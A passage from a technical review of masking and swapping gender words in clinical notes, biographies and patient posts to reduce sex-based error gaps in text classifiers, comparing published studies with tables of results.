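| Listed words replaced by neutral ones where possible | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 51.7% | 0.72 |

All three methods removed a good part of the signal, but none came close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The paraphrasing program, designed to hide identities in general, changed about half of all characters but did only slightly better than replacing a few listed words. It also lost about a third more of the content. The absolute figures are less certain than the comparison because GPT-4o-mini also supplied the "correct" answers about each person's sex, and a stronger model might guess sex more accurately.

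Duong and colleagues also show how a test for leakage can go wrong. They replaced each sex word with its opposite, so "she" became "he" and "husband" became "wife". GPT-4o-mini was then misled about the sex of 74% of the people, and by some common measures this was the most private version. But the text still contained the information in reverse. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%. A low score for guessing gender therefore indicates privacy only if it is close to chance, and only against a reader who doesn't know how the text was altered.

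The light edits preserved the medical content well. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.0% of the exam questions correctly with the sex words intact and 73.0% with neutral words. This agrees with what Minot and colleagues found for common diagnoses, but it is a lenient test. The questions are public, so the model may have seen them during training. Many also include other details, such as a pregnancy, that make the patient's sex obvious when it matters.

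## Whether masking narrows the gap in errors between women and men

The gender information left in a masked note can harm patients if it makes a classifier miss more ill people of one sex than of the other. To test for this, researchers have to train a classifier with and without masking and compare its true positive rates for women and men each time. In the largest test of this kind, De-Arteaga and colleagues predicted people's occupations from online biographies, and several later experiments reuse their data. Biographies and patient notes both describe people in the third person, and in both, gender is linked to the label. But biographies contain no symptoms, and gender is never a good reason to predict someone's occupation, whereas sex is sometimes a good reason to suspect a disease.

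### Predicting occupations from biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations, including nurse, physician, surgeon, dentist and psychologist. They then trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography. One used the words in the text, one used averaged embeddings, and the third was a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word.

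With the gender words left in, the word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but a smaller share of those whom the classifier recognised:

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if the smaller group also has the lower true positive rate, it makes up a smaller share of the people a classifier correctly identifies than of those it should identify. The same applies in screening. In the invented test set with 200 depressed women and 100 depressed men, the classifier found 80% of the women and 60% of the men, so men were 33% of the depressed patients but only 27% of those it found. If a hospital trained its next classifier on the patients found by the last one, the men's share could shrink further. When De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated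 such repeated use for occupations, the imbalances grew with each round.

The surgeons fit a general pattern. All three classifiers tended to recognise women better in occupations with many women and men better in occupations with many men. Masking weakened the correlation between an occupation's error gap and its share of women, but didn't remove it:

| Classifier | Correlation with gender words | Correlation after masking |
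|---|---|---|
| Words in the text | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Overall accuracy stayed about the same after masking. For the word-based classifier, an occupation's share of women accounted for about 72% of the variation in the error gap between women and men before masking and 55% afterwards. These percentages are the squares of the correlations.

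These correlations do not measure the size of the gaps. If masking had halved every gap, the correlation would have stayed the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that masking made the gaps smaller, though some remained very large. They show the individual gaps only in charts.

Some gap was to be expected, because the masked biographies didn't meet the condition for equal error rates set out earlier. A probe that used the words in the text predicted gender correctly for 65.5% of them, and a neural network for 68.2%. The researchers selected equal numbers of women and men from each occupation for this test, so the probes couldn't succeed just by predicting that nurses are women.

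### How much the gap shrinks

Later studies of the same biographies report the size of the gap. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, used a similar recurrent network and a longer list of gender words. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, fine-tuned BERT and a related model, ALBERT. They used only the seven occupations with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men, which may be why their gaps are larger.

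| Study and model | Gap without masking (points) | Gap with masking (points) | Reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost and colleagues, recurrent network | 9.1 | 7.0 | 23% | 81.8% → 80.4% |
| Orgad and colleagues, RoBERTa | 8.5 | 7.2 | 16% | 86.1% → 85.1% |
| Tokpo and colleagues, BERT | 13.5 | 12.5 | 7% | about 98% for both |
| Tokpo and colleagues, ALBERT | 13.8 | 12.7 | 8% | about 98% for both |

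Masking narrowed the gap in every case, but at least three quarters of it remained. The reduction in Orgad and colleagues' experiment is statistically significant over ten training runs, but Tokpo and colleagues' reductions are smaller than their error margins of one to three points. Masking also lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in the first two studies.

A longer word list did not guarantee a larger reduction in the gap. Tokpo and colleagues considered the usual list very limited, so they added first names and a general collection of gendered nouns. That collection includes words such as "duchess" and "cowboy", which probably occur in few professional biographies.

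Tokpo and colleagues also used a form of swap test to measure how much the predicted probability changed when they swapped the gender words. Masking the training texts reduced this change by 35% for BERT and 65% for ALBERT. A developer who relied on the swap test would have thought masking worked far better than the error rates suggest.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since a classifier that guesses at random has no error gap. In a second task, Tokpo and colleagues trained the models to detect abusive comments about women and men. With ALBERT, masking reduced the gap in false positive rates from 11.5 to 2.5 points. But average accuracy fell from 89% to 79% for comments about women and from 92% to 82% for comments about men, and accuracy varied widely between training runs.

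### An embedding method that widened the gap

Prost and colleagues compared masking with the standard method for removing gender from embeddings, one of the two that Gonen and Goldberg had criticised. The standard method removes the gender component from neutral words such as "nurse" but keeps it in words such as "she". This method increased the average gap from 9.1 to 11.9 points.

The researchers explained the increase by averaging the gender component over all the words in each biography. About 95% of the words were neutral, and their small, irregular gender components obscured the signal from the few gendered words. Removing the gender component from the neutral words removed that noise, so the classifier received a clearer signal of the person's gender. A probe's accuracy at predicting gender rose from 86% to 88%.

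A stronger version of the method removes the gender component from every word and gives "he" and "she" identical embeddings. It reduced the gap to 6.9 points, almost the same as with masking, and the probe's accuracy to 66%, compared with 68% for masking. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell by only 0.1 points, perhaps because the sentences stayed complete. Only giving paired words the same embedding reduced the gap to 8.0 points, half the full method's reduction. This step, which resembles replacing "he" and "she" with one neutral word, reduced accuracy less than deletion did but also narrowed the gap less.

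### Masking compared with balancing the training data

The retraining experiment by Orgad and colleagues, described earlier, also compares masking with balancing. Balancing by subsampling discards biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, while oversampling repeats biographies of the smaller group. The table shows the researchers' totals divided by the 28 occupations. Higher compression means a probe can extract gender more easily.

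| Remedy | Average gap (points) | Gap after retraining the last layer | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Masking | 7.2 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Subsampling | 5.7 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Oversampling | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.5 |

Subsampling reduced the gap about twice as much as masking, although it left far more gender information in the model. The depression example with 1,000 women and 1,000 men suggests why. Subsampling would keep 150 women and 150 men labelled depressed, and 700 of each without the label. The word "she" would then appear in half of the notes with the label and half of those without it, so its factor would be 1. The factor for "husband" would also be 1, as in the earlier example with equal depression rates. Balancing therefore removes the benefit of using any sign of gender to predict the label, including signs nobody has thought to list.

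Balancing the training set may also help if female surgeons describe their work differently from male ones. In that case, a classifier trained on a set with 15% women mainly learns how men describe it. After balancing, the women's descriptions count just as much. Masking can't correct this problem, because the classifier can miss female surgeons without detecting their gender.

Retraining the last layer removed most of the benefit of subsampling, raising the gap from 5.7 to 7.7 points. The new layer learned from unbalanced data in which gender predicts occupation, and the internal representation still contained gender information that the layer could use. With masking, the gap stayed at about 7 points, even though the retraining data contained all the pronouns.

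Like the correlations reported earlier, this result contradicts the claim that masking merely hides bias. If masking only hid it, the gap should have returned once the texts stated gender and using it could help the new layer's predictions. Instead, the small improvement from masking lasted, and anyone who compared the error rates could see the gap that remained.

Masking narrowed the gap only when Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. When they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the last layer, the average gap was 11.0 points without masking and 11.3 with it. Subsampling still reduced the gap to 5.8. A hospital that adds a simple classifier to a ready-made language model may therefore gain nothing from masking its training notes.

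Balancing medical data discards real differences in how common an illness is among women and men, and it can leave very few examples when the dataset is small. Sogancioglu and colleagues had only 10 women with alcohol abuse in their training set, so subsampling would have left 20 positive examples in total.

### Deleting more than pronouns

Baksi and colleagues started with biographies that had the pronouns removed and still found gaps between women and men, so they concluded that deleting pronouns was not enough. Deleting another 75 gendered words narrowed the gap in every occupation. They got a similar reduction when they instead chose the words by how far each word's embedding leaned towards the female end of the scale.

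Unlike Tokpo and colleagues, they selected only words that were common in the biographies, which may explain their better result. They don't report how accurately the classifiers predicted occupations after the deletions, so we don't know whether deleting the words made the predictions less accurate.

Baksi and colleagues also tried balancing, but it made no difference to the gap, which conflicts with Orgad and colleagues' result. Baksi and colleagues balanced biographies without pronouns, while Orgad and colleagues balanced complete ones, but this doesn't really explain the disagreement, because balancing should weaken the link between gender and occupation in both cases. Developers therefore can't assume that balancing will narrow the gap on their own data.

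### Anxiety in children's notes

The most direct evidence from health texts comes from *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, the study of anxiety in children. The researchers used records from a children's hospital in Cincinnati. They fine-tuned Clinical-BigBird, a language model pretrained on clinical text, to distinguish children who were later diagnosed with anxiety from others of the same age and sex. They trained a separate classifier for each of five ages between 5 and 15, using only notes written before the diagnosis. The classifiers were weak, averaging 61% accuracy where guessing would give 50%.

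The classifiers missed more girls than boys at every age. On average, they missed 45% of the girls who were later diagnosed and 36% of the boys, a gap of 9 percentage points. False alarms were about equally common for girls and boys.

A gender shortcut is an unlikely cause. Because the researchers matched the children by sex, half of the boys and half of the girls had anxiety, and "she" did not help to predict the label. They looked for the cause in the content of the notes instead. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average. At age 5, boys' notes came more often from specialist departments such as neurology, while girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics. On average, only 54% of all the words used about boys or girls appeared in the notes of both.

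The difference in note length can't explain much of the gap. The classifiers received at most 1,000 tokens per child, or about 730 words for both boys and girls. At age 15, the full notes were almost equally long, yet the gap was 13 points, as large as at age 5. Vocabulary is a more plausible cause, since the overlap between the words in boys' and girls' notes was smallest at those two ages. But the overlap was only slightly larger at age 8, when the gap was 4 points.

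The researchers tested two remedies, separately and together. The first was a form of masking that replaced names with labels such as "person1" and pronouns with neutral ones such as "they". The second, filtering, removed the 20% of sentences with the lowest average TF-IDF scores, which consist mostly of common words. For comparison, the researchers also removed 20% of sentences at random. These are the averages of the published rates for the five ages:

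| Training notes | Boys missed | Girls missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 45.2% | 9.2 |
| Names and pronouns neutralised | 43.2% | 53.6% | 10.4 |
| Least informative sentences removed | 35.6% | 42.0% | 6.4 |
| Both | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 |
| Random sentences removed | 38.2% | 48.0% | 9.8 |

Masking alone did not narrow the gap. The researchers report that it grew by 0.8 points, slightly less than the rounded rates suggest. The classifiers trained on neutralised notes also flagged fewer children overall, so they missed more boys and more girls but raised fewer false alarms. The advertised reduction in bias of up to 27% came from filtering, which narrowed the gap by 2.4 points according to the researchers. They credit both steps in their conclusion, but adding masking to filtering did not narrow the gap further. Classifiers trained with both steps missed more girls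 than those trained on the original notes.

Even the effect of filtering is uncertain. At age 5, filtering reduced the gap from 13 points to 2, but almost entirely because the classifier missed more boys (34% instead of 24%). At age 10, it widened the gap from 8 points to 14. The test sets contained between 852 and 1,278 children, half of them with anxiety, so the gap at any one age has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points. The overall finding that the classifiers missed more girls is fairly secure, but a change of 2 or 3 points could be chance.

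This experiment is a poor test of masking in one respect, because its data, like Sogancioglu and colleagues' balanced depression data, had no link between sex and diagnosis for masking to break. Only the training notes were changed, so the names and pronouns left in the test notes could still affect predictions. The experiment does show that a classifier can miss more girls than boys for reasons that neutralising pronouns doesn't address.

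### How little other health evidence there is

Very few studies of health texts report error rates for each sex before and after masking, and the largest recent ones do not. Guerra-Adames and colleagues, for example, compared the average urgency scores their model gave men and women, and found that neutralising emergency records nearly eliminated the difference. Error rates are harder to define for triage because, as they point out, there is no accepted standard for deciding whether a nurse rated a patient correctly.

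Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave emergency cases to five large language models. Gemini 3 Flash gave different scores to the two versions of a case in 11.7% of gender-swapped pairs, but in only 0.5% after the patient's name, age and gender were removed. Most of that drop was inevitable, because masking makes the two versions nearly or completely identical. The remaining 0.5% is about the rate at which the model changed its answer when it received the same case twice.

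Young and Matthews also compared the models' scores with whether the hospital later admitted the patient. Before masking, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version of a case as less urgent about twice as often as it did the male version. Yet its scores corresponded to hospital admission almost equally well for women and men, with a difference of 0.013. So a model can fail the swap test badly even when its scores correspond to patients' outcomes about equally well for both sexes.

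## Training on masked notes compared with training on swapped notes

A hospital can try to make a depression classifier ignore "she" by deleting the word from the training notes. Swap augmentation instead keeps the word and adds a gender-swapped copy of every note with the same label. The two methods have much the same effect on how a word-count model treats the pronoun, but they can have very different effects on a model built on pretrained embeddings. This is especially true if the notes it later classifies still contain pronouns, as happens when a developer masks a research dataset and the hospital then runs the classifier on ordinary notes.

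### Words the classifier never saw in training

A classifier that averages embeddings scores a note by how far its average lies along some direction w. Exchanging n pronouns in a note of N words changes the score by:

(n / N) × w · (she − he)

Training on masked notes gives the classifier a direction w that separates depressed patients from others, but the notes don't contain "she" or "he", so training can't correct how those words score along w. Suppose that "tearful" scores 0.8, "she" 0.3 and "he" −0.1, because the text used to train the embeddings linked women with sadness. Replacing ten uses of "he" with "she" then raises the score as much as adding five mentions of "tearful" (10 × 0.4 = 5 × 0.8).

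De-Arteaga and colleagues found signs of this in an appendix to their study of biographies. They trained a neural network on biographies without gender words, then gave it biographies that contained them. It put much more attention weight on "she" than a network that had seen the word throughout training. They attribute this to the embeddings, which let a network respond to words missing from its training texts. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, though.

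Masking names can cause the same problem. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that some developers replace names with placeholders in training, although the classifier will be used on texts that contain real names.

### Four versions of the same training notes

Sogancioglu and colleagues measured the effect on patient notes. They built classifiers for depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse and other psychiatric disorders from 844 labelled MIMIC-III notes. They used four sets of embeddings: word2vec, trained on Google News; BioWordVec, trained on medical abstracts; ordinary BERT, trained on Wikipedia and books; and Clinical-BERT, trained on MIMIC-III.

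For each of the 16 combinations, they trained a support vector machine on four versions of the notes:

- original, with the gender words intact
- swapped, with every gender word exchanged for its opposite
- neutralised, with gender words deleted or replaced by words such as "patient"
- augmented, with the original and swapped notes together

They tested every classifier on unmasked notes, each paired with its swapped copy. The table gives the mismatch ratio and the macro F1 for two of the four conditions:

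| Condition and embeddings | Mismatch: original | Mismatch: neutralised | Mismatch: augmented | F1: original | F1: neutralised | F1: augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, word2vec | 4% | 25% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Depression, BioWordVec | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Depression, BERT | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Depression, Clinical-BERT | 1% | 7% | 1% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
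| Alcohol abuse, word2vec | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Alcohol abuse, BioWordVec | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Alcohol abuse, BERT | 14% | 3% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Alcohol abuse, Clinical-BERT | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The word2vec depression classifier had the worst result, as neutralising its training notes raised the mismatch ratio from 4% to 25%. When the patient was not depressed, the classifier trained on neutralised notes flagged the male version of the note only about half as often as the female version. For one depressed patient's note, the classifier trained on original notes gave a 51% probability of depression with female pronouns and 48% with male ones. The probabilities were 64% and 48% after training on neutralised notes, and both were 51% after training on augmented notes.

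Neutralising raised the mismatch ratio in seven of the 16 combinations, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in one. In every combination, swap augmentation brought the ratio to between 0% and 2%, lower than neutralising did.

Swapping the pronouns in the training notes reverses any link between gender and label but leaves the embeddings unchanged, which helps to show where a classifier's preference came from. For alcohol and substance abuse, where most of the positive training notes were about men, all eight classifiers flagged male versions more often when trained on the original notes and female versions more often when trained on swapped notes. They had therefore learned the preference mainly from the training notes, so neutralising could remove much of it. For depression, the training notes were balanced. The word2vec classifiers flagged female versions more often and the BioWordVec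 classifiers flagged male versions more often, whether or not the pronouns were swapped in training. That preference must have come largely from the embeddings, which neutralising doesn't change.

When trained on the same masked notes, the classifiers for depression, alcohol abuse and substance abuse were biased in opposite directions depending on their embeddings. Classifiers using embeddings built on news, Wikipedia and books flagged female versions of notes more often, while those using embeddings built on medical text flagged male versions more often.

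Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The depression test set had 211 pairs, so a rise from 1% to 3% is only about four more pairs, while the rise from 4% to 25% is about 45 more. Sogancioglu and colleagues tuned each classifier separately, which may have contributed to the largest jump, though they report consistent results with two other types of classifier.

They conclude that augmentation does not harm predictive performance, which is true on average. The mean F1 over the 16 combinations was 0.68 with original notes, 0.69 with neutralised notes and 0.70 with augmented notes. But most of the gain from augmentation came from two word2vec classifiers that scored below 0.60 with the original notes. For alcohol abuse, augmentation lowered F1 with three of the four embeddings and neutralising never lowered it, so a developer of an alcohol classifier could reasonably prefer neutralising.

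The test notes include only three women with alcohol abuse and two with substance abuse, so the study can't show which method finds ill women and ill men equally often. It also tests masking only during training.

### A leakage check that scored below chance

Sogancioglu and colleagues also checked whether their neutralised notes could still be used to predict gender. They trained gender classifiers on the depression notes and scored them by averaging the share of women and the share of men identified correctly. Guessing gives a score of 0.50. Classifiers trained on the original notes scored between 0.91 and 0.98, while those trained on neutralised notes scored between 0.32 and 0.37. The researchers took this as evidence that the remaining text was not enough for a model to infer gender.

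The scores don't support that conclusion. A classifier without any information about gender should score about 0.50, not 0.32. Reversing every answer of the classifier that scored 0.32 would raise its score to 0.68, so its answers were related to gender, but in the wrong direction. With 59 women and 152 men in the test set, chance alone would rarely produce a score as low as 0.37, let alone 0.32.

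The likely cause is again the mismatch between training and use. The researchers trained these classifiers on notes without pronouns but tested them on notes with pronouns, whose embeddings could have pushed the answers in the wrong direction. The check therefore doesn't measure how much gender information the neutralised notes contain. Measuring that requires masking the test notes too and training the classifier enough, as in Minot and colleagues' longer run with BERT.

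### Neutral words that change the prediction

A neutral word that replaces "he" or "she" can itself change a classifier's output. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* (Gin, ten Cate and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24,187 pieces of written feedback on 552 medical students. It used a version of BERT, pretrained on medical literature and fine-tuned on film reviews, to estimate the probability that a text was positive. Compared with male pronouns, female pronouns lowered that probability by about 5 percentage points and gender-neutral pronouns by about 10. Neutralising pronouns only in the feedback would therefore have made every student's assessment look more negative.

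The researchers instead neutralised both the film reviews and the feedback, and retrained the model. They found that feedback about men was 1.3 points more positive than feedback about women. A model biased towards male pronouns by 5 points would have hidden such a small difference. Masking worked here because the researchers controlled both the text used to train the model and the text it scored.

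Even when a developer masks at both stages, the classifier can learn to associate a placeholder with a label. In Garg and colleagues' classifier for toxic comments, the placeholder for words such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim" scored 54% for toxicity on its own, presumably because many of the training comments that contained it were abusive. Masking lowered the score for "Some people are gay" from 98% to 61% but raised the score for "Some people are straight" from 2% to 61%. A depression classifier could similarly learn to associate a placeholder such as GENDER with depression if clinicians use more pronouns in notes about depressed patients.

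### What a swapped copy adds to training

Swap augmentation adds no new words. It works by making any dependence on gender words costly during training. Take a depressed patient whose note would score 73% if pronouns had no effect. Suppose the classifier instead gives 88% to the female version and 50% to the male one, which is an equal shift up and down in log-odds. Logistic regression penalises each prediction by −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label:

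- with the pronoun effect: (0.127 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.410
- without it: 0.313

Training minimises this penalty, so it favours the classifier that ignores the pronouns. With masked training notes, the penalty doesn't depend on how the classifier would treat "she".

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) called the method "counterfactual data augmentation" and exchanged pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". Garg and colleagues compared it with masking in their toxicity classifier, and also with a third method that penalises differences between the two versions directly. If g(x) is the classifier's score before its conversion to a probability, and x′ is the swapped text, the third method minimises:

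ordinary training loss + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

A larger λ makes the classifier treat the two versions more alike. These are the results in percentage points, with masking applied in both training and use:

| Method | Average score change after a swap | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in true negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Placeholder | 0.0 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Swap augmentation | 12.7 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
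| Direct penalty, λ = 5 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 4.1 |

Here swap augmentation hardly reduced the effect of a swap. On artificial non-toxic sentences, it increased the effect from 18.0 to 22.6 points. The two methods that removed all or nearly all of the effect widened the gap in true positive rates and narrowed the gap in true negative rates. Overall performance stayed the same with every method.

Several differences could explain why swap augmentation worked so much better for Sogancioglu and colleagues than for Garg and colleagues. A binary gender swap has only one alternative, so one extra copy of each note covers it, whereas Garg and colleagues had 35 identity terms in training. Garg and colleagues also measured every change in the score, while the mismatch ratio counts only changes that cross the threshold.

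Swap augmentation also has a smaller advantage in experiments with fine-tuned models. In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) compared 63 combinations of model, training text and word list on film reviews. They gave each classifier an all-male and an all-female version of every review. Averaged over their published results, the scores for the two versions differed by 0.59 percentage points with ordinary training, 0.50 when gender words were deleted from the training reviews, and 0.49 with swapped copies. Deleting pronouns increased BERT-base's average preference for male versions from 0.13 to 0.31 points. The researchers conclude that the bias came mainly from pretraining, which neither method undoes. All these effects are tiny and would rarely change a prediction.

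There is little evidence on whether swap augmentation narrows the error gap. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that simple pronoun swaps cut a gender gap from 7.2 to 0.7 points but lowered overall accuracy to 95.6%. Training with varied paraphrases written by a language model left a gap of 1.9 points, with 99.1% accuracy. Such high accuracy suggests that the task was easy, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

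### Proxies and impossible patients

Swap augmentation leaves proxies in the notes, just as masking does. In the earlier naive Bayes example, "husband" appeared in 123 of 450 notes labelled depressed and 297 of 1,550 others. Adding a copy of every note with only the pronouns exchanged doubles all four numbers:

- "she": (450/900) / (1,550/3,100) = 1
- "husband": (246/900) / (594/3,100) = 1.426

The pronoun no longer has any effect, but the factor for "husband", and therefore the error gap, is exactly what it was after masking.

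Swapping "husband" and "wife" as well can solve this problem. If "wife" is as common in men's notes as "husband" is in women's, and as rare in women's notes as "husband" is in men's, both words end up in 21% of the notes with the label and 21% of those without it, so their factors are 1. But "hysterectomy" can't be swapped in this way because it has no male counterpart.

Leaving such words unchanged produces notes about impossible patients. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause", and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) mentions "he gave birth". Researchers can leave such notes out. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases from their study of emergency triage and did not make swapped copies of another 22 sex-linked cases among 9,368.

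The more serious problem is that a swapped note can describe a plausible patient but have the wrong label. If a woman's abdominal pain is caused by an ectopic pregnancy, the swapped copy describes a man with the same pain and the same diagnosis. A classifier trained on both would learn to predict ectopic pregnancy in men. Garg and colleagues found a similar problem in classifying toxic comments. Their direct penalty made the classifier miss 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, and in 27 of these the identity word affected whether the comment was toxic. They suggest making swapped copies only where the label should stay the same, which in medicine requires a clinician's judgement for each condition.

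The swap can also go wrong because "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes a version that uses grammar to choose between them, so "her teacher was proud of her" becomes "his teacher was proud of him".

Developers can combine the two methods. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, added both masked and swapped copies to the training data and reduced the effect of swaps on two text classification tasks. The training data would then at least include both kinds of note that a classifier might be given in use.

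### Removing weights instead of words

Sogancioglu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping is difficult when a person's gender shows throughout their own writing rather than just in a few pronouns. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem in transcripts of older people's speech. They removed parts of the model that responded to gender and left the transcripts unchanged.

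In one dataset, 183 women and 107 men, some with dementia, described a picture. The other had 394 interview transcripts from 70 people. BERT's ability to detect dementia differed between women and men in both datasets, even after the researchers balanced the data.

Their main method, the Dual Filter, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of BERT to detect dementia, and record how much each weight changes.
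2. Fine-tune a second copy to predict the speaker's gender, using only healthy people's transcripts, and record the changes again.
3. List the k% of weights that changed most in each copy.
4. Choose weights from the gender list and set them to zero in the dementia model.

The researchers tried removing three different sets of weights: those on both lists, those only on the gender list, and all those on the gender list. A second method trains one model on dementia and then on gender, unfreezing one more layer at a time. It removes the weights that changed most in each layer during the gender training.

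They tested the filters under a severe shift between training and use. In one setting, about 17% of the women and 83% of the men in the training data had dementia, and the test data had the reverse pattern. A model that used gender as a shortcut would therefore tend to be wrong. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.5 for guessing on these data. Removing 10% of the weights, all from the overlap between the two lists, had this effect:

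| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gap in false positive rates between women and men | 22 points | 3 points |

The filter therefore removed most of the gap in false alarms and reduced performance only slightly. The two tasks seem to share some weights, since removing the weights on both lists reduced the gap. Removing every weight on the gender list harmed dementia detection more. Filtering only the final classification layer was not enough, which suggests that the model's use of gender was spread across its layers.

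These figures are promising but uncertain. Each test set had 150 transcripts, and in this setting only about 12 came from healthy women, so different outputs for a few people could change the gap considerably. The researchers had to sample the same transcripts repeatedly to create the shifts, and they acknowledge the duplicates may weaken the findings. They also tried many filter strengths, and the table shows one of the better results, whereas a hospital would have to choose the strength before seeing the test data.

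Sheng and colleagues did not report the gap in true positive rates or compare the filter with masking or swap augmentation. The filter doesn't need a word list, but it requires gender labels for training and access to the model's weights. It also can't distinguish harmful uses of gender from medically sound ones, and the incidence of dementia does differ between women and men.

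## Text that patients write or speak themselves

In patient notes, clinicians refer to the patient as "she" or "he" throughout. Patients who describe their own symptoms write "I", which has no gender in English. When their text does contain "she" or "he", the pronoun usually refers to somebody else, as in these two invented posts by people with depression:

| | Post by a woman | Post by a man |
|---|---|---|
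| Original | I can't stop crying and I feel like a terrible mother. My husband says I should see someone, but he's worn out too. | Haven't slept in weeks. Snapping at everyone, skipping the gym. My wife thinks I should see someone. She's probably right. |
| Pronouns neutralised | I can't stop crying and I feel like a terrible mother. My husband says I should see someone, but they're worn out too. | Haven't slept in weeks. Snapping at everyone, skipping the gym. My wife thinks I should see someone. They're probably right. |
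| Family words neutralised too | I can't stop crying and I feel like a terrible parent. My spouse says I should see someone, but they're worn out too. | Haven't slept in weeks. Snapping at everyone, skipping the gym. My spouse thinks I should see someone. They're probably right. |

Neutralising the pronouns removes no word that refers to the writers. The woman's original post contains "he" and the man's contains "she", so a classifier that learned from clinicians' notes that "she" indicates a female patient would misidentify the gender of both writers. A swap test limited to pronouns would also fail, because it would change only the partner's pronoun.

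With the family words neutralised as well, neither post states anybody's gender. But the woman's post still mentions crying and guilt, while the man's uses shorter sentences and mentions irritability and the gym. Many readers would guess each writer's gender correctly, as the Swedish students often did with letters from cancer patients. Crying, guilt and irritability are the symptoms, so the developer can't delete them.

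### Clues to gender in first-person text

Clues to a writer's gender add up over many posts. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, studied two Twitter datasets that lacked reliable gender labels. They trained a word-count model to predict gender from tweets, and it was right for 83% of the people in its test data. Some people may have stated their gender outright, so that figure doesn't show how well a model could predict gender after masking.

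Even "I" is a weak proxy for gender. Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I" and "we" more than others do. Aguirre and colleagues found that women generally used these words more than men, whether or not they were depressed. A classifier that treats "I" as a sign of depression will therefore tend to give healthy women higher scores than healthy men. Masking "I" would prevent that but would also remove evidence of depression. That evidence is less useful for men of colour, because in neither dataset did those who were depressed use these pronouns noticeably more than those who were not.

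The same phrase can also predict different things depending on who writes it. Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*, trained one depression classifier on men's Reddit posts and another on women's. "My mum" pointed towards depression in men and away from it in women, while "my son" did the opposite. "My husband" pointed strongly away from depression in men, but not in women. A single classifier that isn't given the author's gender has to compromise between these associations.

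This is an argument for giving the classifier the author's gender, though Aguirre and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added demographic labels. Their logistic regression could only add a fixed amount to each group's score. It could not give a phrase such as "my husband" a different weight for each group.

### Differences in performance between women and men

Sherman and colleagues used posts by 1,334 people who had written in Reddit's depression forum and 1,532 who had not. They took each person's gender from the label users can attach to their posts in two other forums, AskMen and AskWomen. Aguirre and colleagues used two datasets. The larger one has tweets by 1,400 people who had mentioned a depression diagnosis and 1,400 others.

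*The Role of Gender* (Gierschmann, 2024), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, examines BDI-Sen, a dataset of Reddit sentences labelled with the 21 symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire. Gierschmann traced the sentences with symptoms to 9 women and 11 men, added sentences without symptoms from other users, and tested a version of BERT pretrained on posts about mental health.

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) uses transcripts of clinical interviews with 186 people to compare a fine-tuned model, Mental-RoBERTa, with GPT-4o-mini, which was given one labelled interview as an example. Of the people interviewed, 23 of the 85 women and 19 of the 101 men had scored as depressed on a questionnaire.

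| Study and model | Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman and colleagues, trained on men | Performance score | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Sherman and colleagues, trained on women | Performance score | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Aguirre and colleagues, White users | F1 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Aguirre and colleagues, users of colour | F1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Gierschmann, 21 symptoms | F1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
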